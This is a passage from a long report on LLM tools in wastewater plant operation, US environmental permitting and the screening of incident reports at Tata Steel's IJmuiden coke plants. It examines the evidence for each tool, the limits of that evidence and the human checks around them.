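According to Stock, Talk to My Plant gives people information and recommendations. Veolia eventually wants plants to perform "autonomous actions under human supervision". Stock does not specify which equipment the system would control or what supervision would involve. Supervision could mean that an operator approves every change, or only that someone responds to alarms.

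Veolia was testing the system at twelve sites in France, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and elsewhere. Stock reports no error rates, user tests or savings for it. The article gives figures for other Veolia tools, but Veolia is the only source for them. They include cuts of up to 60% in carbon footprint and up to 100% in chemical use with a digital twin, a computer model of a plant updated with live data.

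Veolia also reports that software that calculates set-points saves 5% to 15% of electricity at medium-sized plants. That description closely matches the Purecontrol system. If it is the same one, the independent estimate of 5.4% under full-time control is near the bottom of Veolia's range, and the 3.0% that plants saved in practice is below it.

Veolia's staff also have VeoliaSecureGPT, a general assistant that draws on the company's knowledge base. Veolia's IT teams built it in two months and opened it to all 180,000 employees with a computer connection. Stock suggests that a field operator might use it to troubleshoot a local problem, so operators may get advice about a plant from this general tool as well as from the one Veolia designed for that purpose.

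### What the BioWater test measured

Five LLM judges scored the research hypotheses of the small model BioWater. In the same study, from September 2026, Xu and colleagues also compared BioWater with people. The task was to tell the original abstract of a research paper from an altered version. The papers were on biological wastewater treatment and were published between March and June 2026, after the developers had trained the models. Another LLM, GLM-5.1, changed the findings in each abstract but not the background or methods, and the researchers edited the result. For example, "enhanced nitrification" might become "impaired nitrification".

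The models did not answer in words. The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P)

P is the probability that the model gives to each word or word fragment, given the text before it. A model that gave every word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

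BioWater scored slightly higher than Ministral-3:8b, the model it came from, and both scored between 88% and 92% on 84 abstracts. Gemma4:e4b, another small model, scored about 81%. The 30 human experts averaged about 77%. Each expert judged 12 abstracts, including two easy ones to check that they were paying attention, and could swap any abstract they did not fully understand. The researchers excluded 13 other people who failed the easy questions.

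The models' lead over the experts is probably real, but BioWater's lead over Ministral is only about three abstracts out of 84, too few to show that the specialised training helped on this task. The models may also have had an advantage that has little to do with wastewater. An LLM rewrote the findings, and if that left slightly unnatural wording, a perplexity score could reflect it regardless of whether the model had learned enough to identify the true finding.

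Even a perfect score would show little about running a plant. The test used no sensor readings, permits or equipment, and the model did not have to notice any problems. An operator has to decide what to do with readings that may be false, without being given two options, one of which is certain to be right. The human group consisted of 10 students and 20 academics, so the result does not show that BioWater would outscore operators. Xu and colleagues note that it has not been tested with incomplete or noisy plant data.

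BioWater generated the hypothesis that a nitrogen-removal process depended on the balance between sulphur compounds and organic matter. The researchers chose this hypothesis for a laboratory test, revised the model's plan for the experiment and ran it in 205-millilitre bottles at 30°C. The results supported the hypothesis. This is evidence that the model can help researchers who already know the subject well.

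### Adding a forecast to an LLM

Numerical models can predict a problem, and an LLM can explain the prediction to the people who have to act. In *Leveraging Temporal Fusion Transformers and Domain-Specific LLMs for Real-World Industrial Sensor Forecasting*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ben Yosef (2025) tried this combination on data from 31 sensors at a plant that removes liquid hydrocarbons from natural gas. The plant has seven parallel processing lines.

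A neural network used the last 96 minutes of data to predict one critical measurement for the next 12. If the forecast crossed a threshold of 5.4, a second program tried different flows through the lines, rerunning the forecast each time, to find the smallest cut that would prevent this. Testing every combination originally planned would have taken an estimated 5 to 22 days, so Ben Yosef restricted the search to the three lines that most affected the forecast. The program then found a plan in about two and a half minutes. GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) wrote a report on the cause and the remedy, using passages retrieved from engineering textbooks. The whole process took 4 minutes and 43 seconds.

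One engineer who knew the plant judged six versions of the report, each based on more information than the last. The first contained nothing new to her. She found the final version the most useful because it showed that the supposedly identical lines contributed differently to the problem. That finding came from the forecasting network, and the LLM put it into words. Of one version she wrote, "I cannot easily judge the accuracy of the prediction", so her comments show whether the reports seemed useful, but not whether their advice would have worked.

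An error in Ben Yosef's main example makes its advice impossible to follow. The data ended at 13:02 and the forecast crossed the threshold at 13:13, but the plan was to cut the flow at 12:43, 19 minutes before the software had the data it needed to make the forecast. The search program had produced this plan by changing past flows to see what would have prevented the problem. A newer LLM might have flagged the impossible time, but it would still have needed a new plan from the search program. Ben Yosef ran everything on historical data, so nobody at the plant had to act on the report.

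A simulator can avoid this error by keeping the past fixed. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes one built from two years of data from the Avedøre plant in Denmark. It uses past readings only to estimate the plant's present state. The operator enters an aeration plan, and the simulator predicts ammonium, nitrate and oxygen, aiming to cover the next 12 to 36 hours. It also tolerates gaps in the data, as 43% of the plant's readings were missing. An LLM agent could run such a simulator before recommending a set-point, and the operator could then compare the predicted ammonium at 2.0 and 1.2 mg/L of oxygen. Simethy and colleagues tested their simulator on recorded data and did not connect it to an LLM.

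### Keeping advice separate from control

An LLM could also send its recommendations straight to the equipment. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Making waves*, propose that LLM agents coordinate a plant's existing models and controllers without replacing them. They also say that invented facts and weak specialist knowledge limit the agents' reliability.

The BioWater study gives a more detailed division of labour, with three scenarios for how often a plant might use an LLM. The scenarios are assumptions for estimating costs and environmental effects, and no plant has tried them.

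| Task for the LLM | 80 calls a day | 180 calls a day | 360 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the state of the plant | Hourly | Every 30 minutes | Every 15 minutes |
| Diagnose anomalies | Every 2 hours | Every 30 minutes | Every 15 minutes |
| Recommend aeration changes | Every 4 hours | Hourly | Every 30 minutes |
| Recommend chemical and sludge changes | Every 4 hours | Every 2 hours | Hourly |

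In the first scenario, operators still make most of the decisions. In the second, the LLM recommends aeration changes at most once an hour, and conventional controllers still determine the final set-points. The third also requires a separate software layer to check that the recommendations are safe.

The main reason to limit the calls is that the bacteria need time to respond. If the set-point changes again too soon, nobody can tell what the previous change did. Cost matters less. Xu and colleagues estimate about 2 US cents per call for GPT-5.5, so 360 calls a day would cost around $7. They calculate that running BioWater on a local computer becomes cheaper above about 253 calls a day. Both estimates assume prompts of about 600 tokens (words or word fragments), which leaves little room for a day of sensor readings, the permit and the maintenance log. Longer prompts would cost more, but the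 total would probably remain small compared with a plant's power bill.

The study lists three limits on the controllers in the second scenario but gives no values for them. A deadband makes the controller ignore small differences, so that it does not keep adjusting the blowers needlessly. A ramp limit restricts how fast a setting may change. A minimum holding time keeps each new setting in place for at least a certain period.

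Suppose the LLM recommends lowering the oxygen set-point from 2.0 to 1.2 mg/L. With a deadband of 0.1 mg/L, the controller would act on this recommendation but not on a later one to move from 1.20 to 1.25. If the controller may lower the set-point by only 0.2 mg/L at a time and must hold each level for two hours, the set-point drops to 1.8 at once and reaches 1.2 after six hours. These limits would also apply if an operator typed in the new value by hand, so they work even when nobody has checked the advice carefully.

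They can give the operator time to discover bad advice, though they cannot correct it. If the sensor reads 1 mg/L too high, the true oxygen level falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.2 mg/L. With a half-saturation coefficient of 0.25 mg/L, nitrification runs at 76%, 71%, 62% and then 44% of its maximum speed. The last step slows nitrification the most, and the operator has six hours before it to notice rising ammonium.

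An interlock is a rule in the control system that blocks an action or forces another one whenever a certain condition holds, whatever a person or an LLM has requested. It can stop the process without waiting for the operator. At this plant, an interlock might cancel the change if ammonium at the outlet passes 3 mg/L, well below the limit of 5. It should then run the blowers at a fixed high output until someone has checked the oxygen sensor. Going back to an oxygen set-point of 2.0 would not be enough, because the controller would still rely on the faulty sensor and leave only 1.0 mg/L of oxygen in the water. The interlock also needs a working ammonium sensor, which the plant has to clean and test separately.

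## Permit drafting and application checks in US states

A permit writer set the ammonium limit in the wastewater example, and several US states are now testing software that could draft such limits. Most states run the national discharge permit system (NPDES) themselves. The *South Carolina Code of Regulations*, on Justia, lists the usual steps. A plant applies, and the agency writes a draft permit and a fact sheet explaining it. It then gives public notice, takes comments and sometimes holds a hearing before issuing the permit. The review schedule on Justia allows 180 days for a new or larger discharge.

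An LLM can help with the reading and writing at almost every step. It can look for gaps in the application, find the limits in the old permit, write first versions of the new permit and fact sheet, and sort the comments. The limit itself often comes from a calculation, which ordinary software can do. One common method works out how much pollutant the plant can add before the river exceeds its water quality standard:

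limit = (C × (R + E) − U × R) / E

Suppose the highest concentration allowed in the river after mixing is 1.4 mg/L, the concentration upstream is 0.2 mg/L, the river's dry-weather flow is 30,000 cubic metres a day and the plant discharges 10,000 cubic metres a day. The limit on the concentration in the plant's discharge is then 5.0 mg/L. If the dry-weather flow has halved since the last permit, the limit should be 3.2 mg/L. A draft that kept the old limit of 5.0 mg/L would read well but set the limit too high.

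### South Carolina's Permit Pro

South Carolina's environmental agency is developing a tool called Permit Pro to renew permits for minor wastewater plants. Henderson (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection*, a report for the association of state environmental agencies, describes how it works. The software extracts data from the application, past limits and supporting documents, writes a draft permit and flags inconsistencies. Staff review, correct and finalise every draft. Henderson does not name the underlying model.

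The state's requirements for the supplier appear on BidNet Direct, a site that lists public contracts. The software must check applications for completeness and highlight missing values. It must also produce drafts that follow best practice in content and format, and let users edit and approve them and suggest improvements to the model. The requirements limit downtime to 24 hours but set no minimum accuracy, so a supplier could meet them all with a tool that often gets permit limits wrong.

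Under the requirements, the software must also track user activity, and the supplier must keep system logs for at least 90 days and archive them for at least a year. Henderson says that Permit Pro keeps complete audit trails. If the agency keeps them long enough, they would help an inspector in the fourth year of a five-year permit find out where a limit came from.

The agency has reported these times per permit from user testing:

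| Task | Before | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the application | 2.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Extracting limits | 50–75 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Drafting the permit | 15–35 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Total | 67.5–112.5 hours | 7.5 hours |

Henderson also reports a much larger reduction in drafting time, from about 100 hours to 15 minutes. The 15 minutes may be the time the software takes to produce a draft, and the 7.5-hour figure is probably a better guide to the work left for staff. The agency estimates that the tool frees more than 75 hours and saves about $4,000 per permit, but Henderson does not report the number of permits tested.

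Henderson also does not give an error rate, which is the more serious gap. Most of the saving comes from extracting limits, where a mistake can do the most damage. If staff have to search the old documents again to confirm each number, much of the saving could disappear. Otherwise, the agency needs other evidence that the numbers are right.

South Carolina is also building a completeness checker that rates each submission as pass, partial or fail, with comments. The state has tried the idea on stormwater pollution plans. Applicants will still be able to submit their forms after a fail, so a mistaken rating will not prevent anyone from applying. The tool will also show staff which parts of a form cause problems, so they can fix the form.

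### What AI added in Virginia

Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality has cut its average permit processing time from 339 days to about 115. StateTech's *Virginia DEQ Uses AI to Speed Environmental Permit Reviews* (2026) attributes the cut to operational improvements. In July 2026, the department's AI tool had completed a proof of concept but was not yet in production, so there is no reason to credit it with any of the reduction. The department's director, Michael Rolband, said of the earlier improvements, "We can't get any better", and hopes that AI will allow further progress.

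The tool compares an application with a checklist for its permit type. It colour-codes the results and cites the section of the rules that the applicant has not met. A reviewer can look up that section, so a false objection is fairly easy to spot, but when the tool misses a gap, there is no citation to check.

Virginia first tried the tool on old applications to its water protection programme, which covers wetlands. The state expects more of these applications as federal wetlands rules change. According to Henderson, the tool also assessed technical questions, such as whether the applicant had shown a sufficient need for the project, and flagged points for a person to review. It cut the review of a complex permit to 2.5 hours, at an estimated cost of $130 to $200, but Henderson does not say how long this took before.

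The tool also exceeded a "typical pilot benchmark" of a 70% success rate, but Henderson does not define success. The effect of the tool's errors depends on their type. Applicants lose time if it rejects complete applications, while staff may later find the gaps in incomplete ones it passes, unless they have come to trust the green marks.

Virginia plans to give applicants direct access to the tool for a fee. They could then fix missing documents before submitting, which should save everyone time. But they could also reword a weak justification until it passed, so a pass would be weaker evidence on a question of judgement than on whether a map is included.

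Agencies can also save a lot of time without language models. Route Fifty's *North Carolina environmental agency embraces automation, process improvement* (2026) describes a construction site permit that staff used to handle with paper files and emails they wrote themselves. Automating the process and its reminders cut staff time on that permit by 73% and brought in over $1.2 million in overdue fees.

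### How many states use AI

Henderson counts at least 36 states and the District of Columbia that are using AI in their environmental agencies or preparing to. The count did not come from a formal survey, so other states may have projects too. States needed to have done little preparation to be included. Connecticut qualified because it was drafting a request for information from AI developers, and Maryland's entries include a plan to find out which staff use ChatGPT.

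The report lists 34 internal uses and 14 public-facing ones. Fourteen of the 48 fall under permitting, including chatbots, summaries of applications and searches of a site's permit history. Others, such as processing travel paperwork, have little to do with pollution decisions. The list mixes working tools with plans, so it shows widespread interest but not how many permits AI has helped to write.

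### Tests on environmental impact statements

Published tests of LLMs in this area mostly concern environmental impact statements. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), US federal agencies must prepare these reports before major actions that could significantly affect the environment. They are not permits, but they require similar work with long technical documents.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called NEPAQuAD. Experts chose nine impact statements and took ten passages from each. The researchers used GPT-4 to write questions and answers from the passages, then filtered them down to 1,590 pairs. They tested five models on the questions under four conditions: with no document, the whole document, three retrieved passages, or the passage containing the answer.

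| Model | No document | Whole document | Retrieval | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 63.7% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 66.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8% | 65.9% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.0% | 61.8% | 72.9% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.4% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 72.7% |

Retrieval raised every model's score, while giving the models the whole document helped little or lowered their scores. This is partly because GPT-4 and Claude could take only 128,000 tokens and the longest statement had more than 600,000, so the researchers had to cut text that may have contained the answer. Gemini could take far more text, but it still scored about ten points higher with three retrieved passages than with the whole document.

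It is hard to tell from the scores how reliable the models are. About half the questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50% on them. GPT-4 assigned most of the score for the open questions, though it had written the questions and was one of the models tested. Experts checked 100 of the reference answers and judged 7 to be wrong, so a model could lose marks for correct answers. All five models are now far out of date, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

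PermitAI, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) project behind NEPAQuAD, has since moved from answering questions to drafting. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes DraftNEPABench, a test PNNL built with OpenAI. Nineteen experts prepared its 102 drafting tasks from published impact statements. An AI agent originally designed for programming searches the source documents, writes a section and revises it. PNNL calls the results promising but says the systems still need human oversight. The project also offers SearchNEPA, a search tool covering more than 140,000 documents.

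The time savings for impact statements appear far smaller than those in South Carolina. *DraftNEPABench*, a summary by the consultancy Generation Digital, reports a potential saving of one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15%. Much of the difference may be because a section of an impact statement needs more original analysis than the renewal of a minor permit.

### Invented citations

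An impact statement cites hundreds of studies, so invented references are an obvious risk. But documented cases in environmental reviews are hard to find. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, gives only a hypothetical example. The clearest examples come from related fields.

The Energy Mix's *Expert's Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial* (2026) reports that a government expert in a Vancouver trial used ChatGPT to help compile sources and admitted that he had "failed to validate one of them". In the United States, Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) covers a ruling against the federal health department over its calls for grant applications.

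*How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) describes two kinds of citation error in an earlier health report, *Make America Healthy Again*. Some titles matched no existing paper, and other citations misrepresented real ones. Experts regarded both as signs of AI use. Searching for the title is enough to find the first kind of error, but a checker has to read the paper to find the second. Officials replaced the fake citations and reworded some of the findings attached to them, so the errors had affected more than the reference list.

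### Speed and the pull of a finished draft

Faster permits can help the environment as well as industry. A plant may need a new permit before it can install better treatment, and a long wait can delay the investment. An agency with a backlog also has less time for difficult cases. If software does the routine work on minor renewals, permit writers can spend more time on the plants that could do the most harm.

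The worry is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure seen. In the river example, a permit writer who receives a tidy draft with a limit of 5 mg/L may check the wording and units without asking whether the river's flow has changed. A fluent explanation of the old limit in the fact sheet could make this worse.

Anchoring can also happen when permit writers work by hand, since they often start from the old permit. But someone who spends 50 hours going through the documents has more chances to come across the new flow figure than someone who reviews a finished draft. As a simple precaution, the permit writer could calculate the main limits before opening the draft. This would use up some of the time saved, but it would focus the effort where an error matters most.

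Public comment can also catch a mistake, if someone outside the agency has the time and knowledge to check the calculation. Henderson lists Minnesota and Virginia among the states using AI to group comments and draft responses. An LLM could therefore draft both a permit limit and the reply to a resident who challenges it, so a person needs to re-examine the evidence before sending the reply.

Some environmental professionals would keep LLMs out of this kind of drafting altogether. Conference slides from the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) class drafting full NEPA sections as a frivolous use of AI, and summarising large datasets, with review, as a meaningful one. The objection is that a model relies on patterns that carry over between cases, while an environmental review has to analyse a particular site. This is a good reason to distrust a generic impact analysis,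 but it has less force for a routine renewal, where much of the text does carry over, though the river example shows that the limit may not carry over.

### What EPA's study would need to measure

EPA plans to study automation in permitting during the 2027 fiscal year. According to the draft of its *Evidence Plan* (2026), staff will compare the requirements of the agency's electronic system for air permits with those of the NPDES programme and map which steps each has already automated. They will gather the information through emails, interviews and focus groups with EPA's own experts.

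The study proposed in EPA's draft evidence plan for fiscal year 2027 would produce an inventory, which is useful for planning but cannot show whether automation improves permits. Yet EPA claims in the draft that more automation can "cut years of paperwork down to months or weeks" and reduce mistakes. PEER's *Comments on Draft Fiscal Year 2027 Evidence Plan* (2026), from an advocacy group for public employees, objects that EPA has assumed these benefits before studying them. PEER also wants EPA to consult experts on oversight, the effects on permitting staff and which tasks are unsuitable for automation.

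Fink (2026), in *Public Interest Comment on EPA's FY2027 Evidence Plan*, is more supportive of the plan but finds a similar gap. She recommends recording processing times, workload, backlogs, costs and rework before the tools are introduced, then tracking them along with error rates. The timing of the baseline matters. In Virginia, for example, starting the comparison at 339 days would attribute to AI savings that the department had already made without it.

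Fink also suggests introducing tools in phases. EPA could then compare offices that have a tool with those still waiting for it, much as the study of Veolia's French plants did with aeration software. She proposes comparing three to five leading states as well. Including states that struggled would help, since studying only successful projects would make the tools look better than they are.

For drafting tools, the most important measure would be the share of permits with a wrong or missing condition, both in the AI draft and after staff review. The difference would show how much the reviewers catch. EPA would need a second expert to work out the conditions without seeing the draft, because someone who has seen it may miss the same error as the first reviewer. EPA would also need a fairly large sample, because a small one can easily miss rare errors.

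Some effects would take longer to appear, and Fink recommends tracking compliance and environmental performance after the agency issues a permit. A limit that is too loose can improve the plant's compliance record while the river gets worse, so the study would also need measurements from the river. If EPA came to rely on such tools for its own permit decisions, the federal rules on high-impact AI could also apply.

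## Screening incident reports at the Tata Steel coke plants in IJmuiden

OD NZKG, the environmental service for the North Sea Canal area, is responsible for checking whether the Tata Steel works at IJmuiden, on the Dutch coast, complies with its permit. The works' two coke plants, KGF1 and KGF2, reported 707 incidents to the service in 2025, almost two a day. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, November 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam prototype that uses an LLM to screen these incidents. Jurkevicius and Hsu built it entirely from public data.

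### Two plants under enhanced supervision

OD NZKG placed both plants under enhanced supervision on 20 June 2023. Its announcement letter, *Aankondiging plaatsing onder verscherpt toezicht* (2023), cites a sharp rise since mid-2022 in incident notifications, mostly about emissions to air, and in nuisance reports from residents, mostly about smells. OD NZKG had also had to impose another penalty order over raw coke (coke not baked long enough). It set several goals in the letter, including fewer emissions from incidents and the reporting of every unusual incident. According to a question in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the supervision stayed in force after a second evaluation because Tata Steel had not met the goals.

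In April 2026, OD NZKG announced that it intended to withdraw both plants' permits. Provincie Noord-Holland's *Intrekken vergunningen Kooks- en Gasfabriek 1 en 2 Tata Steel* (2026) explains that the plants had far exceeded their limits for substances such as heavy metals, benzene and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), and that penalties had too little effect. The company had told the province that it could end the breaches only by closing the plants. The withdrawal was still a plan in late September, according to Nieuws.nl's *Van Veldhoven* (2026).

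Tata Steel also faces a criminal case. Van Dijk (2026), in *De milieustrafzaak tegen Tata Steel*, reports that prosecutors accuse it of deliberately letting harmful substances escape almost 600 times between 2018 and 2025 by producing raw coke, and of failing to report three incidents in 2023. The court has not yet ruled, and Rechtspraak's *Start strafzaak tegen Tata Steel* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 20 November, as preparatory. The allegation about reporting matters for the prototype because it can screen only the incidents that the plants report.

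### From a notification to a recommendation

The software first estimates where the emission went. It treats each incident as a puff of gas that leaves the chimney and travels in a straight line with the wind. The wind data come from Schiphol airport, about 25 km away, because nearer weather stations have large gaps in their records. A place counts as downwind if its direction from the chimney differs from the puff's direction by no more than

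θ(x) + 15°, where θ(x) = c − d × ln x

Here x is the distance in kilometres, and c and d depend on how strongly the air is mixing. In neutral conditions c is 8.333 and d is 0.724, so θ is 7.8° at 2 km. The extra 15° allows for uncertainty about the wind direction and makes up about two-thirds of the cone's width. With it, the cone reaches 22.8° to each side, or about 800 metres at 2 km.

The software then calculates when the puff would arrive. At a wind speed of 5 metres per second, the puff takes about seven minutes to travel 2 km. The software takes the reading for that moment from the nearest air monitor in the cone. It also looks for complaints from postcode areas in the cone, allowing residents 90 minutes to report what they noticed. It calculates the puff's path and timing but not its concentration.

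A template turns the notification, weather, readings and complaints into a paragraph of English. The software uses this paragraph to search the plants' 42 permit conditions, which are in Dutch, and gives the eight best matches to the LLM. The LLM writes an event report with a summary, an assessment of severity, the conditions that may apply, preliminary observations on compliance and a list of missing evidence. The LLM may cite only the eight conditions it was given.

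At the end of the month, the LLM gets all the event reports and some statistics. It ranks the incidents by severity and recommends whether the month requires a formal investigation, starting its answer with "Yes", "No" or "Inconclusive". An inspector would then decide what to do.

### Working out a severity score

The severity score measures how unusual the air was at the monitor. For each pollutant, the software calculates a z-score:

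z = (reading − average of the past 30 days) / standard deviation over the same 30 days

Jurkevicius and Hsu give the example of a coarse dust (PM10) reading of 48.26 micrograms per cubic metre, against an average of 24.3 and a standard deviation of 12.1:

z = (48.26 − 24.3) / 12.1 = 1.98

The software takes the highest z-score among the pollutants, apart from nitrogen dioxide, which it reports separately. It then divides by one plus the number of other incidents at either plant within three hours before or after:

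severity = highest z-score / (1 + number of nearby incidents)

If the highest z-score is 1.98 and there were no other incidents, the severity is 1.98. With one other incident it is 0.99, and with three others it is 0.50.

The division is meant to avoid blaming one incident for pollution that several may have caused, but it also ranks incidents lower when several occur close together. Four incidents in a cluster would each score 0.50 and rank below a single incident with a z-score of 0.6, although the air was much dirtier during the cluster. Scores would often be lowered this way, because even if the 74 incidents of March 2025 had fallen at random times, more than four in ten would have occurred within three hours of another. Listing each cluster as one entry, with its full z-score, would serve an inspector better.

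The 30-day average causes another problem because it includes the plants' everyday emissions. If steady pollution had raised the average to 40, the same reading of 48.26 would give a z-score of only 0.68. The score can therefore detect an hour of unusually high pollution but not a month of steady pollution, so a monitor may rarely show anything unusual even where residents breathe dirty air every day.

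Many incidents also lack a suitable reading. Only two of the six monitors measure gases, so readings for the gases most typical of coke ovens, such as sulphur dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, exist for 18% of the year's incidents. For 117 incidents at KGF1, no monitor was downwind and the software gave no score. For 160 incidents at KGF2, the software fell back on a dust monitor 0.3 km away that was not in the plume's path. Jurkevicius and Hsu consider this monitor close enough to be informative, but its reading may be a poor measure of a puff that blew the other way.

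### Citing the other plant's rules

A single set of conditions covers both coke plants in much the same words, so a search can easily return a rule for the wrong plant. Jurkevicius and Hsu tested this on the 74 incidents of March 2025. GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, wrote the reports.

They compared three main designs. The first combined searches by meaning and by matching words. The second added a re-ranker, a model that reads the incident paragraph together with each candidate condition and scores how well they fit. The third also moved conditions for the other plant to the bottom of the list.

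| Design | Reports citing the other plant's conditions | Factual faithfulness | Context precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined search | 58.1% (43 of 74) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| With re-ranker | 47.3% (35 of 74) | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| With re-ranker and plant filter | 0% | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The two right-hand columns show common automatic quality scores, which another LLM assigns. Factual faithfulness is the share of claims in a report that the incident paragraph or the retrieved conditions support. Context precision measures whether the search ranked relevant conditions above irrelevant ones. Both scores hardly changed while the share of reports with a wrong-plant citation fell from more than half to none.

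Suppose KGF1 is allowed to emit 10 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of chimney gas and KGF2 is allowed to emit 20. After an incident at KGF1, the search returns the condition for KGF2, and the report gives the limit as 20. The claim counts as faithful because the retrieved text contains that number, and context precision is high because a dust limit is relevant to a dust incident. Neither score depends on which plant the rule covers, yet an inspector who relied on the report would think that an emission of 15 at KGF1 was legal. A reviewer can miss a severe error like this even after opening the cited condition, unless the reviewer also checks which plant it covers.

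The same error could harm the agency in court. Companies can object to Dutch enforcement decisions and appeal them, and if the agency cited a rule for a different plant, the company could easily challenge the decision.

As Jurkevicius and Hsu acknowledge, the 0% result shows that the filter works as intended, not that the reports cite the right conditions. They labelled each condition by looking for plant names and emission-point numbers, checked the labels by hand, and used the same labels both to filter the conditions and to count the errors. Any condition that named neither plant counted as shared, so if one of these actually applied only to KGF2, it would pass the filter and not be counted as an error.

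Even in the best design, the LLM that scored faithfulness marked about 17% of the claims as having no support in either the incident paragraph or the retrieved conditions.

A simpler design, with all 42 conditions in a single prompt and each labelled by plant, might avoid much of the retrieval problem. The full set would probably fit, since only three conditions are longer than 512 tokens. None of the designs for IJmuiden took this approach. In the early tests on environmental impact statements, retrieved passages worked better than whole documents, but those documents were far longer and the models much older.

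With the plant filter in place, two smaller models did nearly as well at avoiding the other plant's rules. GPT-5-mini cited them in one report and GPT-5-nano in three. All three models noted in their monthly reports that chimney data were missing, but GPT-5-mini answered "Yes", because an investigation was needed to obtain the data, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano answered "Inconclusive". Each model wrote only one monthly report in this comparison, so the difference could be chance. The disagreement also suggests that the question is badly framed, since the instructions do not specify whether missing evidence is a reason to investigate or to wait.

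### Taking evidence away

Jurkevicius and Hsu then removed one kind of evidence at a time to see how much it mattered. GPT-5.1 wrote all the March reports three times with the full evidence and three times with each kind removed. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the event reports out of 12.

| Evidence | Monthly recommendation in three runs | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Inconclusive in all three | 11.27 |
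| Without air readings | Yes in two, Inconclusive in one | 9.89 |
| Without weather | Yes in one, Inconclusive in two | 11.54 |
| Without complaints | Inconclusive in all three | 11.26 |

Removing the air readings made the model more likely to recommend an investigation. It may have treated the gap as something to investigate, as GPT-5-mini did, or the readings may have been reassuring, since most were fairly ordinary. Either way, an agency would not want a broken monitor to change the recommendation without anyone noticing the cause.

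Three runs with air readings and three without are too few to be sure that the readings had any effect. If the two "Yes" answers had fallen at random among the six runs, both would have been in the group without readings one time in five.

The fall of 1.38 points in the judge's score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the score measures how well a report used the evidence it was meant to use, not whether its conclusion was right. The whole fall came from two criteria, which gave marks for connecting the readings to the permit conditions and for explaining that outdoor readings cannot be compared with chimney limits. A report written without any readings is unlikely to do either.

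Removing the weather data had little effect because the software had already used them to choose the monitors and match the complaints. Without those data, the incidents could not be linked to any readings.

The permit conditions that the reports cited also changed very little, whatever evidence was removed. This was to be expected, because the model received the same eight conditions for an incident each time. The test shows what GPT-5.1 does when evidence is missing, but not what it does when two pieces of evidence conflict. WuYu-EnvLE-Bench, a test of models on Chinese enforcement cases, examines such conflicts.

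### What this means for residents

These results suggest that residents' complaints about an incident could have no effect on the recommendation. Jurkevicius and Hsu attribute this to the permits, which do not regulate complaints and so provide no legal basis for using them. They call for rules that link complaints to incidents and permit conditions, so that residents' reports can count as evidence.

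The prototype's design probably also contributed to this result. The model is instructed to mention complaints when it assesses severity, but the severity score is based only on air readings. The statistics for the monthly report include the average and highest severity but not the number of complaints. The test also removed little information, because only 10 of the 74 incidents in March had a matching complaint. For the other 64, it removed little more than the information that there were no complaints. An average over all 74 incidents could hide a real effect on the 10 with complaints.

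OD NZKG has given complaints more weight than this. In its 2023 letter, it named the rise in nuisance reports as one of the signs that led to enhanced supervision. Provincie Noord-Holland traces a large share of the complaints about Tata Steel to the two coke plants, mainly because of smells and visible emissions. Van Dijk recounts that the criminal investigation followed a 2021 complaint to prosecutors on behalf of residents. Seven residents and a foundation have asked the court to recognise them as victims, according to Nieuws.nl's *Omwonenden willen status van slachtoffer in strafzaak tegen Tata* (2026).

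A complaint is not proof. Jurkevicius and Hsu cite a study of Chinese data in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints, and the number of complaints varied with income and internet access. A tool that only counted complaints would favour neighbourhoods where people have the time and confidence to file them.

But complaints can contain information that the monitors miss. Four of the six monitors measure only dust, so a smell of tar or phenol may be detected only by residents. Complaints also appear to agree partly with the air readings. Over the whole year, the median severity was 0.59 for incidents with a matching complaint and 0.26 for those without. This difference was statistically significant for the two plants combined and for KGF2, but not for KGF1, which has fewer usable readings.

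The complaints that matched no incident may be the most useful, because some could point to emissions that nobody reported. Residents filed 813 complaints in 2025, and the software found 93 matches between complaints and incidents. One complaint can match several incidents, so at least 720 complaints, or 89%, matched none. Some of these probably concern other parts of the steelworks or ordinary operations, and the simple wind model will have missed matches for others. The prototype does not examine unmatched complaints because it starts from the plants' own notifications.

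This also affects how the two plants compare. If one reported every small leak and the other reported only the large ones, the plant with more complete reporting would appear to have more incidents. To help find unreported incidents, the software could also take a cluster of complaints or a high reading and use the wind to estimate where the pollution came from. An inspector could then check whether either plant had reported an incident at that time.

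### What the readings cannot prove

The permit limits what leaves the chimney, while the monitors measure the air outside. The dust reading in the worked example, 48.26 micrograms per cubic metre, is about 0.05 milligrams, so comparing such readings directly with a chimney limit of 10 milligrams would make almost any incident look legal. By the time the gas reaches a monitor, the air has diluted it by an unknown amount and mixed it with pollution from other sources. GPT-5.1's reports nearly always explained this, scoring about 2.9 out of 3 on that criterion.

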